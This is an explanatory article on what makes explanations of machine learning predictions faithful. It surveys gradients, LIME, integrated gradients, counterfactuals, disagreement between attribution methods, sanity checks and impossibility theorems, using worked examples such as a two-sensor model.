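# Prediction semantics: what makes an explanation of a machine learning model's prediction faithful

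## What does it mean for an explanation of a prediction to be faithful?

A machine learning model takes a description of a case and returns a prediction about it. A hospital may use one to estimate a patient's risk of dying, and a bank may use one to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan. Many models combine so many quantities in so many steps that nobody, including the people who built them, can follow how they produced a given output. Explainable AI, a research field that largely overlaps with interpretable machine learning, develops methods for explaining such outputs. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately represents what it claims to represent about the model's behaviour. The main difficulty is identifying that claim, because many methods give only a number or a highlighted word, and the reader has to guess what it is meant to represent.

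### Models and the data behind them

The model is a function f, the input is a list of feature values x, and the prediction is the output f(x). *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neural network for critical care, where the features include age and pre-existing conditions and the outcome of interest is death. Developers usually obtain f through supervised learning, which starts from training data, past cases with recorded feature values and outcomes. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions are close to the recorded outcomes. Developers hold back some of the cases as a test set to check whether the model also predicts well on cases it was not trained on.

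The data are only a sample. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, distinguishes the system in the world, the dataset that people draw from it, and the function that approximates the relation in the dataset. The data distribution describes how often each combination of feature values occurs. In hospital records, age and blood pressure are correlated, and some combinations never occur, such as a six-year-old who has smoked for forty years. The model will still return a risk for such a patient. Researchers call this an off-distribution input, and much of the dispute over what explanations mean arises because the function has values for these inputs too.

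### The forms an explanation can take

Most of the explanations discussed here are local, meaning they explain one prediction for one input. Global explanations describe the whole model.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance. The standard example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the method LIME. A model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists the symptoms with weights. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

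A rationale selects some of the features without scoring them. In an example from Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a model checks a claim against a piece of evidence, and the rationale might highlight the words "Rodney", "California" and "USA". People commonly make a rationale from an attribution by keeping the few features with the highest scores (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

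A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input that would have received a different prediction. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 is denied a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000. A rule gives conditions under which the prediction stays the same. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on German credit data rejects an applicant and also rejects similar applicants who are under 26.5 years old, have no checking account and have savings below 100 DM.

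An explanation by example points to other cases. A bank could show the applicant the past borrowers most like her and what became of their loans. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) also classifies counterfactuals as explanations by example, but unlike other examples, they show how the input would have to differ to change the prediction. An explanation can also be a sentence, such as "the claim is false, because the article dates the treaty to 1848". Language models can produce such sentences after an answer, or write out steps of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it.

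### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on language processing, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, and most later work follows that distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness, in their wording, is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose developers add a text generator to a classifier and train the generator on explanations that humans wrote. It will learn to produce reasons that humans find good, but nothing in that training ties its output to what the classifier did.

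In their example of the harm, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here because, unlike one that looks odd, it gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that scores the words of a text. It highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users soon trust the highlights that look sensible and distrust the ones that don't, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Sun therefore treats usefulness as a third property, alongside plausibility and faithfulness.

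Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The argument is sound for people who rate explanations by how good they look, but people can still take part in other ways. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This can be tested by comparing the observer's predictions with the model's actual outputs, regardless of the observer's opinion of the explanation.

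### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

By 2020, it had become common for papers to declare an explanation method unfaithful after finding a case where it failed. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive because such a case can always be found, and they called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". An explanation only approximates the reasoning behind a decision, so there are more possible reasoning processes than explanations to describe them, and for some inputs the explanation must differ from the reasoning. Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded something similar when they wrote that an explanation can often be completely faithful only if it is the complete description of the model. They asked instead for local fidelity, which means that the explanation agrees with the model in the vicinity of the input.

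Jacovi and Goldberg wanted a graded standard of faithfulness instead of a yes or no, so that people could say when a method is faithful enough to use. They suggested looking at how faithfulness varies across models and tasks, and across inputs. A method might do well on the sentiment of film reviews and badly on question answering. Similarly, a user could rely on an explanation for a group of similar inputs, or for a single input, even if the method fails elsewhere. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the graded standard outright, and concludes that the result of any check on an explanation must be graded too.

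The argument from approximation applies only to explanations offered as a stand-in for the model's whole reasoning, though. The statement that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 concerns only one other input, and it is either true or false. An explanation can therefore be strictly faithful if its claim is narrow enough.

Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree also requires a scale. Jacovi and Goldberg left the exact formulation to the field, and six years later Shanklin and colleagues still describe faithfulness as a relation that is common in the literature but incompletely specified. Researchers have filled in the missing parts differently, so two tests of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

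### "Age: 0.3"

Take a patient of 70 for whom the hospital's model returns a risk of 0.6, and suppose that the explanation reads "age: 0.3". A doctor might understand this in several ways:

- If the record gave her age as 50 and nothing else changed, the model would return 0.3 less.
- The model gives patients of her age a risk that is on average 0.3 higher than the risk it gives patients in general.
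- People of 70 in her condition die more often than younger people, and 0.3 is the difference.

The first reading can be true when the second is false. If most of the 70-year-olds in the records came in for minor operations, the model may give them a low risk on average, yet return a higher risk whenever someone raises the age in a record and changes nothing else. The number alone gives no reason to prefer either reading.

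The sentence "with an age of 50 and every other entry unchanged, the model would have returned 0.3 instead of 0.6" has a semantics, because it makes a claim and it is clear what would make that claim true or false. Anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model once more. Haufe and colleagues hold that without a "well-defined formal interpretation" it is unreasonable to call a list of numbers an explanation at all. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) take a similar view in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, which divides an explanation into evidence and interpretation. Evidence is anything one can extract from the model, such as its parameters. An interpretation is a hypothesis about what role that evidence plays, and it has to be testable like any other hypothesis. On this account, "age: 0.3" is evidence that still lacks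 an interpretation.

People can read more into a checkable explanation than it states. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She works out that she can save $5,000 a year and plans to reapply at 34. She assumes that her age will make no difference, and probably also that a balance above $14,000 would serve as well as exactly $14,000. The bank's statement covers neither assumption, and for a complicated model both may be false even if the statement is correct. Günther and colleagues want providers to state the limits of their advice alongside it. Their card for another applicant, whom the model advises to save 100 DM, includes two such limits. Saving more would also work as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and changing jobs may invalidate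 the advice.

### What an explanation may be about

The first two readings of "age: 0.3" are about the model, and the third is about patients. More generally, an explanation may be about the model's behaviour (which outputs it returns for which inputs), its internal computation (the steps from input to output), or the world that produced the data.

Two programs can behave identically but compute their outputs differently. For example, one program might add two numbers, while another doubles each, adds the results and halves the sum. Their outputs agree for every input, so any claim about behaviour is true of both or neither, but the claim that the program doubles its inputs is true only of the second. Definitions of faithfulness differ on whether an explanation should match the computation or the behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues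 refer to its behaviour for a particular input. Many tests do not separate the two, because they assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this assumption in the literature but did not endorse it.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) distinguish two sources of error in *Interpretable machine learning*. The model may poorly approximate the relations in the data (low predictive accuracy), and the explanation may poorly describe what the model has learned (low descriptive accuracy). Using an explanation to draw conclusions about the world, such as about patients, requires both kinds of accuracy, while conclusions about the model require only descriptive accuracy. An explanation can therefore be faithful even if the model predicts badly. Such an explanation is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a model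 treats applicants unfairly.

People also want explanations to answer different questions. Haufe and colleagues describe a regulator who asks whether sex unduly affects a hiring model, a physician who asks whether a clinical model relies on features without biological relevance, and a developer who asks which features the model never uses and could be removed. They argue that no single explanation can answer all three questions.

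### Two sensors

Most real models are too complicated to tell whether an explanation is puzzling because its meaning is unclear or because the model is. An example from Haufe and colleagues removes the second possibility. In the version here, there is a true signal Y and an interference X2. Both are standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1), and they are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. One sensor picks up the signal with the interference taken away from it:

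X1 = Y − X2

A second sensor picks up the interference X2 alone. The task is to recover Y from the two readings, and the model simply adds them:

f(x) = x1 + x2

The model is always correct because X1 + X2 = (Y − X2) + X2 = Y. For x = (2, −1), the signal was 1 and the interference −1, so the first sensor read 1 − (−1) = 2. The model returns 2 + (−1) = 1, the correct value.

Which sensor mattered for this prediction?

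The question has no obvious answer here, even though the formula, the data distribution and the way the world produces the readings are all known. The second sensor's reading is independent of Y, so on its own it allows no better guess than the average, 0. The first sensor's reading has a correlation of about 0.71 with Y. The best guess from that reading alone is half of it, which has a mean squared error of 1/2. Adding the second sensor reduces the error to zero. In this case, however, half of the first reading is 1, which happens to be the right answer even without the second sensor.

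## Why do current explanation methods lack a clear meaning?

Standard explanation methods give different answers to the question about the two sensors. The gradient measures how fast the output rises when one feature rises slightly and the others stay fixed. For f(x) = x1 + x2, it is 1 for each sensor, so both sensors get the same score. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value. For x = (2, −1), it gives 2 to the first sensor and −1 to the second, which means the second counts against the prediction. Both calculations are correct, but the word "mattered" is too vague to determine which one to use.

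### Goals without definitions

In an early critique, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton argued that papers called models interpretable without defining the word. Researchers also had different goals for interpretability. Some wanted grounds for trusting a model, some hoped to learn about causes in the world, and others wanted fair decisions.

*Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms. It proposes evaluating interpretability by watching experts do the real task, by watching lay people do a simplified one, or by using a formal proxy that involves no people. Studies with people can show that an explanation helps them, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighter of punctuation marks does, but they can't show what the explanation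 means.

### Explanations as statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, describe the gap more exactly. They treat an explanation method as a functional, which is a function that takes another function as its input. It takes the model f, a data distribution D and the input x, and returns a short list of k numbers:

F(f, D, x) ∈ ℝᵏ

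A method need not use everything it receives (the gradient, for example, does not use D). The definition covers a model's error rate and measures of its fairness, as well as LIME and most other methods that explain single predictions. Statisticians compress data in the same way when they replace a thousand incomes with their mean. Bordt and colleagues therefore call explanations "statistics of functions", and they argue that compressing a function is not enough to explain it.

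To explain anything, the statistic must also have an interpretation. This means that it formalises an intuitive concept, one that people have before they do any mathematics, and that the relation between the formula and the concept is clear. Nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures an informal concept, but Bordt and colleagues describe two kinds of argument that come close:

- In an argument from convergence, several attempts to formalise a concept turn out to be equivalent. In the 1930s, Turing, Church and others gave very different definitions of what it is for a function to be computable, and all of them picked out the same functions.
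- In an argument by derivation, one lists the properties that any formalisation should have and then proves that only one formalism has them all. Cox's theorem argues in this way from requirements on degrees of belief to the rules of probability.

Bordt and colleagues think that counterfactual explanations have an interpretation because they show what would need to change to get a different prediction. They think anchors, which are rules like the one for the rejected credit applicant, have one too, because they formalise the idea that similar cases should get the same label. The limits of both are also clear, since a counterfactual covers only one person and an anchor only one region of inputs.

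Feature attributions fail the test set by Bordt and colleagues. The importance of a feature is an intuitive concept, but the many attribution methods give widely different results. They conclude that the methods cannot all formalise the same concept, which they call divergence.

They expect this to cause harm because people misread even statistics that have a settled interpretation. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, is true. Scientists often take it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Users of attributions similarly take a score of zero to mean that the feature is irrelevant or, if the feature is a protected characteristic such as sex, that the model is fair. A teacher can correct a misread p-value by giving the right interpretation, but a score like "age: 0.3" may not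 have one.

They propose that papers name the specific questions a method answers, which is similar to Haufe and colleagues' call for formal problem definitions. Someone who wants to know whether a model is fair should use a measure of fairness instead of inferring it from attributions.

### How much the methods disagree

As evidence that explanations diverge, Bordt and colleagues cite *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), which set out to measure the divergence. Krishna, Han and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies, 21 of whom had often seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. All but one thought that scores from different methods are not comparable. LIME, for example, returns the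 coefficients of a simple linear model that it fits to f near the input, while SHAP divides the predicted probability among the features. The data scientists still wanted the methods to agree on which features ranked highest.

Krishna and colleagues turned these views into six measures. Four of them use the k highest-scoring features in each explanation. The simplest is the share of these features that the two explanations have in common. The other three count a shared feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign, or both. The last two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. One is rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

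They compared six methods. LIME and KernelSHAP (which estimates SHAP scores) change inputs and observe the outputs. The gradient and gradient times input are the methods applied to the sensors above. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a line from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two.

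On tabular data, six explanation methods were applied to a neural network that predicts risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for more than one defendant. On a classifier of news texts, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words (a rank agreement below 0.1). Results on images were mixed. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of the picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

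The text and image models are of long-outdated types, so these numbers are no guide to how much explanations of current models disagree. The pattern of agreement is more informative. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The sensor example shows why. Both slopes are 1 everywhere, so averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input doesn't change it, and SmoothGrad also gives (1, 1). Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives (2, −1), the same as gradient times input. At least part of the measured disagreement therefore arises because the methods measure different things, and that part is not evidence that any of them is wrong.

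People who have to choose between the methods rarely choose on this basis. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues selected pairs of explanations that strongly disagreed and showed them to 25 researchers and practitioners. Participants picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient times input in 7.0%. Their reasons included a method's publication date, its theory and a match with their intuition. Fourteen participants also encountered such disagreements in their daily work. Seven of them used a rule of thumb and five had no way to resolve the disagreements. The other two would measure fidelity, but the metrics also disagree, as *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* describes.

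*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild et al., 2023) describes a way to train models that lets developers control how much the explanation methods disagree. This may be useful, but it is not the kind of convergence seen in the computability example, where a theorem proves the equivalence for all functions. Two formulas can give the same numbers in one case and still mean different things. For example, the gradient and gradient times input are both (1, 1) for the sensor readings (1, 1), but they differ again at (2, −1).

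### What axioms and sanity checks can exclude

One participant in the second study preferred integrated gradients to SmoothGrad because of its "axioms". Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), and their case for it resembles an argument by derivation. For a baseline input b, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

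The integral is the average slope for feature i on the straight line from b to x. Three of the properties that they ask for, and that integrated gradients has, are these:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only and get different predictions, that feature has a non-zero score.
- Implementation invariance: two models that return the same output for every input get the same scores.
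- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(b).

These requirements exclude some methods. For example, a model with one feature, x, might output x up to 1 and stay at 1 for higher inputs. Its output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline 0 and the input 2, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the plain gradient gives x a score of 0 and violates sensitivity. Integrated gradients gives x a score of 2 · ½ = 1. Implementation invariance excludes any method whose scores differ between two programs that add the same numbers by different steps.

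However, the axioms do not fix the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), the sensors get scores of (2, −1). With a baseline of (1, −1), which is what the sensors would read with the same interference but no signal, the scores are (1, 0). Both sets of scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, and satisfy the other axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose prediction is near zero, but the prediction is exactly zero for both of these baselines.

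Interpreting the second sensor's score of 0 as "the model ignores this sensor" would be the first mistake on Bordt and colleagues' list, because raising the sensor's reading by 1 still raises the output by 1. The score instead means that the first sensor accounts for the whole difference in output between this case and the baseline, which has the same interference but no signal. Although the axioms restrict how scores may behave, the choice of baseline determines what the scores describe.

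Experiments can also rule out methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that score every pixel of an image and display the scores as a heatmap, or saliency map. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the map each time. Everything the network has learned is in its parameters, so a map that stays the same when they are replaced cannot depend on what the network learned.

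When the researchers randomised the network's layers, the gradient's maps changed, but those of guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed almost the same. The guided backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the scores were so disrupted that their rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero.

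Later work weakened the evidence against guided backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check with tasks designed to remove confounding factors. In one task, each image contained a digit and a shape, and the network had to name only one of them. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and both produced maps visibly different from those of a random network. The check did not favour either method, and the paper concludes that it may be too weak to separate existing methods. Researchers still use the check. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, the maps of a newer type of image model changed considerably when its parameters were randomised.

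A method that fails a well-designed version of the check cannot support claims about what the network has learned. Passing is much less informative, because a method that printed the network's parameters in scrambled order would also pass.

### Features that mean nothing by themselves

A reader of a heatmap may not even know what a score is about, whereas "age: 0.3" is at least about age. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023) argue in *Semantic Match* that a single pixel's colour has no meaning on its own, while a doctor can learn something from a systolic blood pressure of 180 even without the rest of the record. In an image, only patterns of pixels have a meaning, and the viewer supplies it. If the highlighted area covers a dog's face, people assume that the model recognised the face. That assumption is doubtful, because Cinà and colleagues reproduce an example in which a very similar heatmap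 accompanies an absurd classification of the same picture.

Cinà and colleagues propose a test for whether a viewer's reading of a heatmap matches the explanation. Suppose a model classifies a picture as a dog and the heatmap seems to highlight the tail. For the reading "this explanation picks out a tail" to hold, other images with a similar explanation should also have their tails highlighted, and other images with tails should produce a similar explanation. These images may belong to another class, such as a panther with a visible tail. They only sketch the procedure, and anyone who carries it out would first have to decide when two heatmaps count as similar.

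Cinà and colleagues conclude that attributions remain usable for tabular data such as patient records, where the features already have a meaning. Text is only partly like this, because some words have a meaning of their own and others only in context. Meaningful features remove only one of the two uncertainties. A doctor who sees blood pressure at the top of the list knows which quantity the score belongs to, but still doesn't know what the score means. Cinà and colleagues say that their point does not concern how a method calculates importance, and that an explanation can match the reader's concepts and still be unfaithful.

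### Several meanings, each of them stated

Importance may not need a single meaning. Bordt and colleagues use the mean and the median to show that a benchmark cannot supply an interpretation, since nobody would run a competition to find out which of the two describes a distribution better. But in their analogy, the mean and the median of the same incomes usually differ, and nobody concludes that either is meaningless. Likewise, disagreement between attribution methods shows that they do not share one meaning, but each may still have its own. The gradient certainly does, because it is a slope and claims about slopes can be checked. Bordt and colleagues can still object that a slope is not clearly what people mean by importance, but that is an objection to calling the number "importance".

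The reply has some theoretical support. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) reports a finding by Han and colleagues (2022) that several of the methods Krishna and colleagues compared each approximate the model over a different neighbourhood of inputs. Two explanations can therefore disagree while each is accurate in its own neighbourhood.

Brughmans and colleagues' experiment shows that even explanations with a clear meaning differ. They ran ten counterfactual algorithms, along with SHAP and anchors, on two kinds of model and 40 datasets. In one case, a model predicted an income below $50,000 for a 26-year-old widow. One algorithm changed the prediction by only adding a capital gain to her record. Another changed the record to that of a 39-year-old, never-married man with a master's degree. Both explanations are true of the model, because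 a counterfactual must change the prediction by definition, and more than one set of changes can do so.

A bank could abuse this freedom. Suppose that its model uses sex, and that several counterfactuals would reverse an applicant's rejection. The bank can give her one that does not mention sex. The counterfactual would be true and its meaning clear, but she would not learn that her sex played a part. Brughmans and colleagues measured how often a feature can be left out in this way. With random forests, a common type of model for tabular data, an average of 99.6% of the features were missing from at least one of the ten counterfactuals for a given case.

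The figure is less alarming than it seems because counterfactuals are meant to be short. An algorithm that changes one feature out of 14 already leaves out 93% of them. Still, it means that a provider who wants to hide a particular feature can nearly always do so without saying anything false. When the provider and the recipient want the same thing, as a doctor and a patient usually do, several true explanations may simply give the recipient more useful information. An applicant who suspects the bank of discrimination also needs to know which other explanations were available and who chose between them.

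## Does an explanation say how the model would respond to a changed input?

An explanation has a checkable meaning if we treat it as a forecast of what the model would return for other inputs. A counterfactual explanation is explicitly such a forecast. Many users also treat attribution scores as forecasts. If they learn that income has a high positive score, they expect the output to rise with income. Whether that expectation is justified depends on how the score was computed.

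### Gradients

The gradient of f at x lists the slope of the output for each feature. Its claim is that if the features change by small amounts h₁, …, h_d, the output changes by approximately

h₁ · ∂f/∂x₁(x) + … + h_d · ∂f/∂x_d(x)

The error of this approximation, divided by the size of the change, must go to zero as the change shrinks. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, prove that for a differentiable model the gradient is the only attribution with this property. One can test a feature's reported slope by running the model at x and at inputs ever closer to x. The reported slope is wrong if the change in output per unit of change in the feature converges to a different number.

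The claim holds only for small enough changes to x, and no fixed distance is guaranteed to be small enough. Potyka and colleagues illustrate this with an anomaly detector whose single feature is an observation's deviation from normal, either negative or positive. It returns about 0.56 for a deviation of −0.5, where the slope is negative. Raising the deviation to 0 lowers the output to 0.5, as the negative slope indicates, but raising it further to 1 increases the output to 0.73. For an input just below 0, the sign of the slope is a reliable guide only over a tiny distance. At 0 the slope is zero, although any change to the feature raises the output. Health risks can behave the same way, because low and high blood pressure may both be dangerous. The sign of the slope is a reliable guide at every distance only if the output never switches between rising and falling as the feature increases.

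Some models have no useful gradient. A decision tree uses thresholds to sort cases into groups and returns the same value for every case in a group. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, even for a 49-year-old patient whose predicted risk would jump at 50.

### LIME

LIME covers changes of ordinary size. It works in four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies z of the input x.
2. It runs the model on each copy.
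3. It gives each copy a weight π(z), which is larger the closer z is to x.
4. It finds the numbers w₀, w₁, …, w_d that minimise the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − w₀ − w₁z₁ − … − w_dz_d)² over all copies, and reports w₁, …, w_d as the scores.

The claim is that no other linear function fits the model better on copies made and weighted in this way. Someone could refute it by drawing new copies in the same way and finding a linear function with a clearly smaller weighted error. The best linear function may still fit badly, so anyone forecasting outputs from the scores also needs to know the remaining error. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, note that the implementations of LIME they know of do not check the fit on held-out copies, so a fit to a small number of copies may not hold for others.

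The scores also depend on how widely the copies vary. Suppose a decision tree predicts a risk of 0.2 for patients under 50 and 0.6 for patients 50 or older, and the patient is 52. If the copies have ages between 51 and 53, age gets a score of 0. If they have ages between 42 and 62, it gets a positive score. Both scores are correct for their range of ages, so a score has no definite meaning unless the range is given.

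The scores also depend on how the input is altered. One version of LIME adds small random numbers to the two sensor readings. The best linear function is then f itself, so the scores are (1, 1). Another version sets some features to zero and fits the output as a linear function of z₁ and z₂, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is kept and 0 if it is set to zero. For x = (2, −1), the output is 2z₁ − z₂, so the scores are (2, −1).

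### Integrated gradients

An integrated gradients score is a claim about how much a feature contributes to the difference between f(x) and the baseline output f(b) if all features move from b to x together, each at a steady speed. The claim covers only the inputs on the straight line between b and x. One can refute it by computing the slope of f with respect to the feature at many points on the line and showing that the average slope, multiplied by the distance the feature moves, differs from the score.

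In general, these scores let a reader predict only that returning all features to the baseline together would lower the output by the sum of the scores. They do not generally show what happens when one feature changes. For example, for f(x) = x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets a score of ½, but setting either one to zero lowers the output by 1.

For the sensors, the gradient of (1, 1) describes how the output would change if one reading were slightly higher. Raising either reading by 0.1 changes the output from 1 to 1.1. The integrated gradients scores of (2, −1) describe how much each reading contributed to the difference between this output and the output for two readings of zero. The second sensor contributed −1 because its reading is negative. Someone who mistook that −1 for a slope would expect the output to fall to 0.9 when the second reading rises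 by 0.1, but running the model would show that it rises to 1.1.

### Counterfactual explanations

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, distinguish between weak and strong counterfactual explanations. A weak counterfactual for an input x is any input with a different label from x. A strong one is the nearest such input, so every input closer to x has the same label as x.

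Suppose the sensors trigger an alarm whenever f(x) is above 0. For x = (2, −1), the output is 1, so the alarm sounds. The input (0, −1) is a weak counterfactual because the output there is −1. The strong counterfactual is (1.5, −1.5), where the output is exactly 0. It is about 0.71 from x, so the alarm sounds for every pair of readings closer to x than that.

One run of the model is enough to check a weak counterfactual. A single closer input with a different label refutes a strong one, but confirming it requires ruling out infinitely many inputs, which is feasible only with some knowledge of how f is built. Practical algorithms search for a nearby input with a different label and return the one they find, so users usually get the weak version, according to Günther and colleagues. The weak version doesn't guarantee that no smaller change would have changed the label.

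### One scheme for several methods

Han and colleagues show that eight popular attribution methods are versions of the same procedure. Each one chooses a neighbourhood of inputs around x, chooses a measure of error, and finds the linear function with the smallest average error over that neighbourhood. LIME compares the outputs of f with those of the linear function, while gradient-based methods compare slopes. The neighbourhoods differ as follows:

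| Method | Inputs in the neighbourhood | Scores for the sensors at (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x plus vanishingly small random noise | (1, 1) |
| SmoothGrad | x plus random noise of a fixed size | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | x multiplied by a factor just below 1 | (2, −1) |
| Integrated gradients with a zero baseline | x multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 | (2, −1) |
| LIME, in the version that switches features off | x with some features set to zero | (2, −1) |

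The methods in the last three rows multiply the input, and the variable in their linear function is the multiplier rather than the reading. Each score is therefore the slope times the feature's value, which gives 1 · 2 and 1 · (−1) for the two sensors.

Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem from this scheme. However well a linear function fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least as large as that of the best linear function over all inputs. For example, let f(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1. The best linear function over this range is the constant ½, whose largest error is ½. The gradient at x = 1 gives the line 2x − 1, which fits very closely near 1 but gives −3 at x = −1, where the model returns 1. The theorem does not establish how far away the bad neighbourhood is, or whether a user has any reason to care about it.

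Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that returns f's coefficients when f is linear. For continuous features, this favours the gradient and SmoothGrad. The recommendation suits a user who wants to forecast the effect of changes. It doesn't count against (2, −1) as an answer to the question about contributions, and anyone who has the readings can divide these scores by them to recover the slopes.

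### Why some scores can be no better than guessing

Users often want to know how the model responds to a change of some definite size. Bilodeau and colleagues show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that some of the most popular attribution scores can be no better than random guessing at answering this question. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to f(x) − f(b), and linear, meaning that if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. Finally, the question must concern the model's behavior in a region around x, with the baseline b outside that region and the model free to vary there.

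A model with one feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

- Model A returns the feature's value, so its output rises everywhere.
- Model B rises with a slope of 3 until the feature reaches 0.5, and falls with a slope of −1 from there on.

Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Completeness requires the only score to equal the difference, so it is 1 for both. Suppose a user sees this score and must say whether the output rises or falls around the input. She can't tell the models apart from the score, so if she answers "rises" with probability p, she is right with probability p for model A and 1 − p for model B. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if she tossed a coin. Linearity extends the argument to models that add up a separate function of each feature, because we can then treat the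 features one at a time.

The theorem applies to integrated gradients because the method satisfies completeness and linearity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) instead summarises the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem also describes the worst case and does not establish how often trained networks resemble model B. A user who knows that the output never falls as the feature rises can exclude model B.

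The theorem does not apply to more direct tests. The gradient, for example, is not complete, and it distinguishes the models, with a slope of 1 for A and −1 for B. It is therefore a valid test for sufficiently small changes. For a change of a given size, one can run the model on the changed input. With the feature at 1.1, model A returns 1.1 and model B returns 0.9. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once a user has defined the task, running the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

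Repeated runs can support a claim about a whole range of inputs only with an assumption about how the model behaves between the tested ones. For example, if the slope never exceeds L in size and the tested values lie a distance s apart, the output at any value between them differs from the output at the nearest tested value by at most L · s/2. The number of runs also grows quickly with the number of features. Testing every combination of ten values for each of 20 features would take 10²⁰ runs, so in practice the user has to decide which changes matter.

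### How much one explanation reveals about the rest of the model

Users also can't infer much about other inputs from the gradient unless they already know something about the model. For example, f(x) = x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x) is a straight line with a tiny ripple. Its output never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. The slope at an input therefore depends almost entirely on where in the ripple the input lies.

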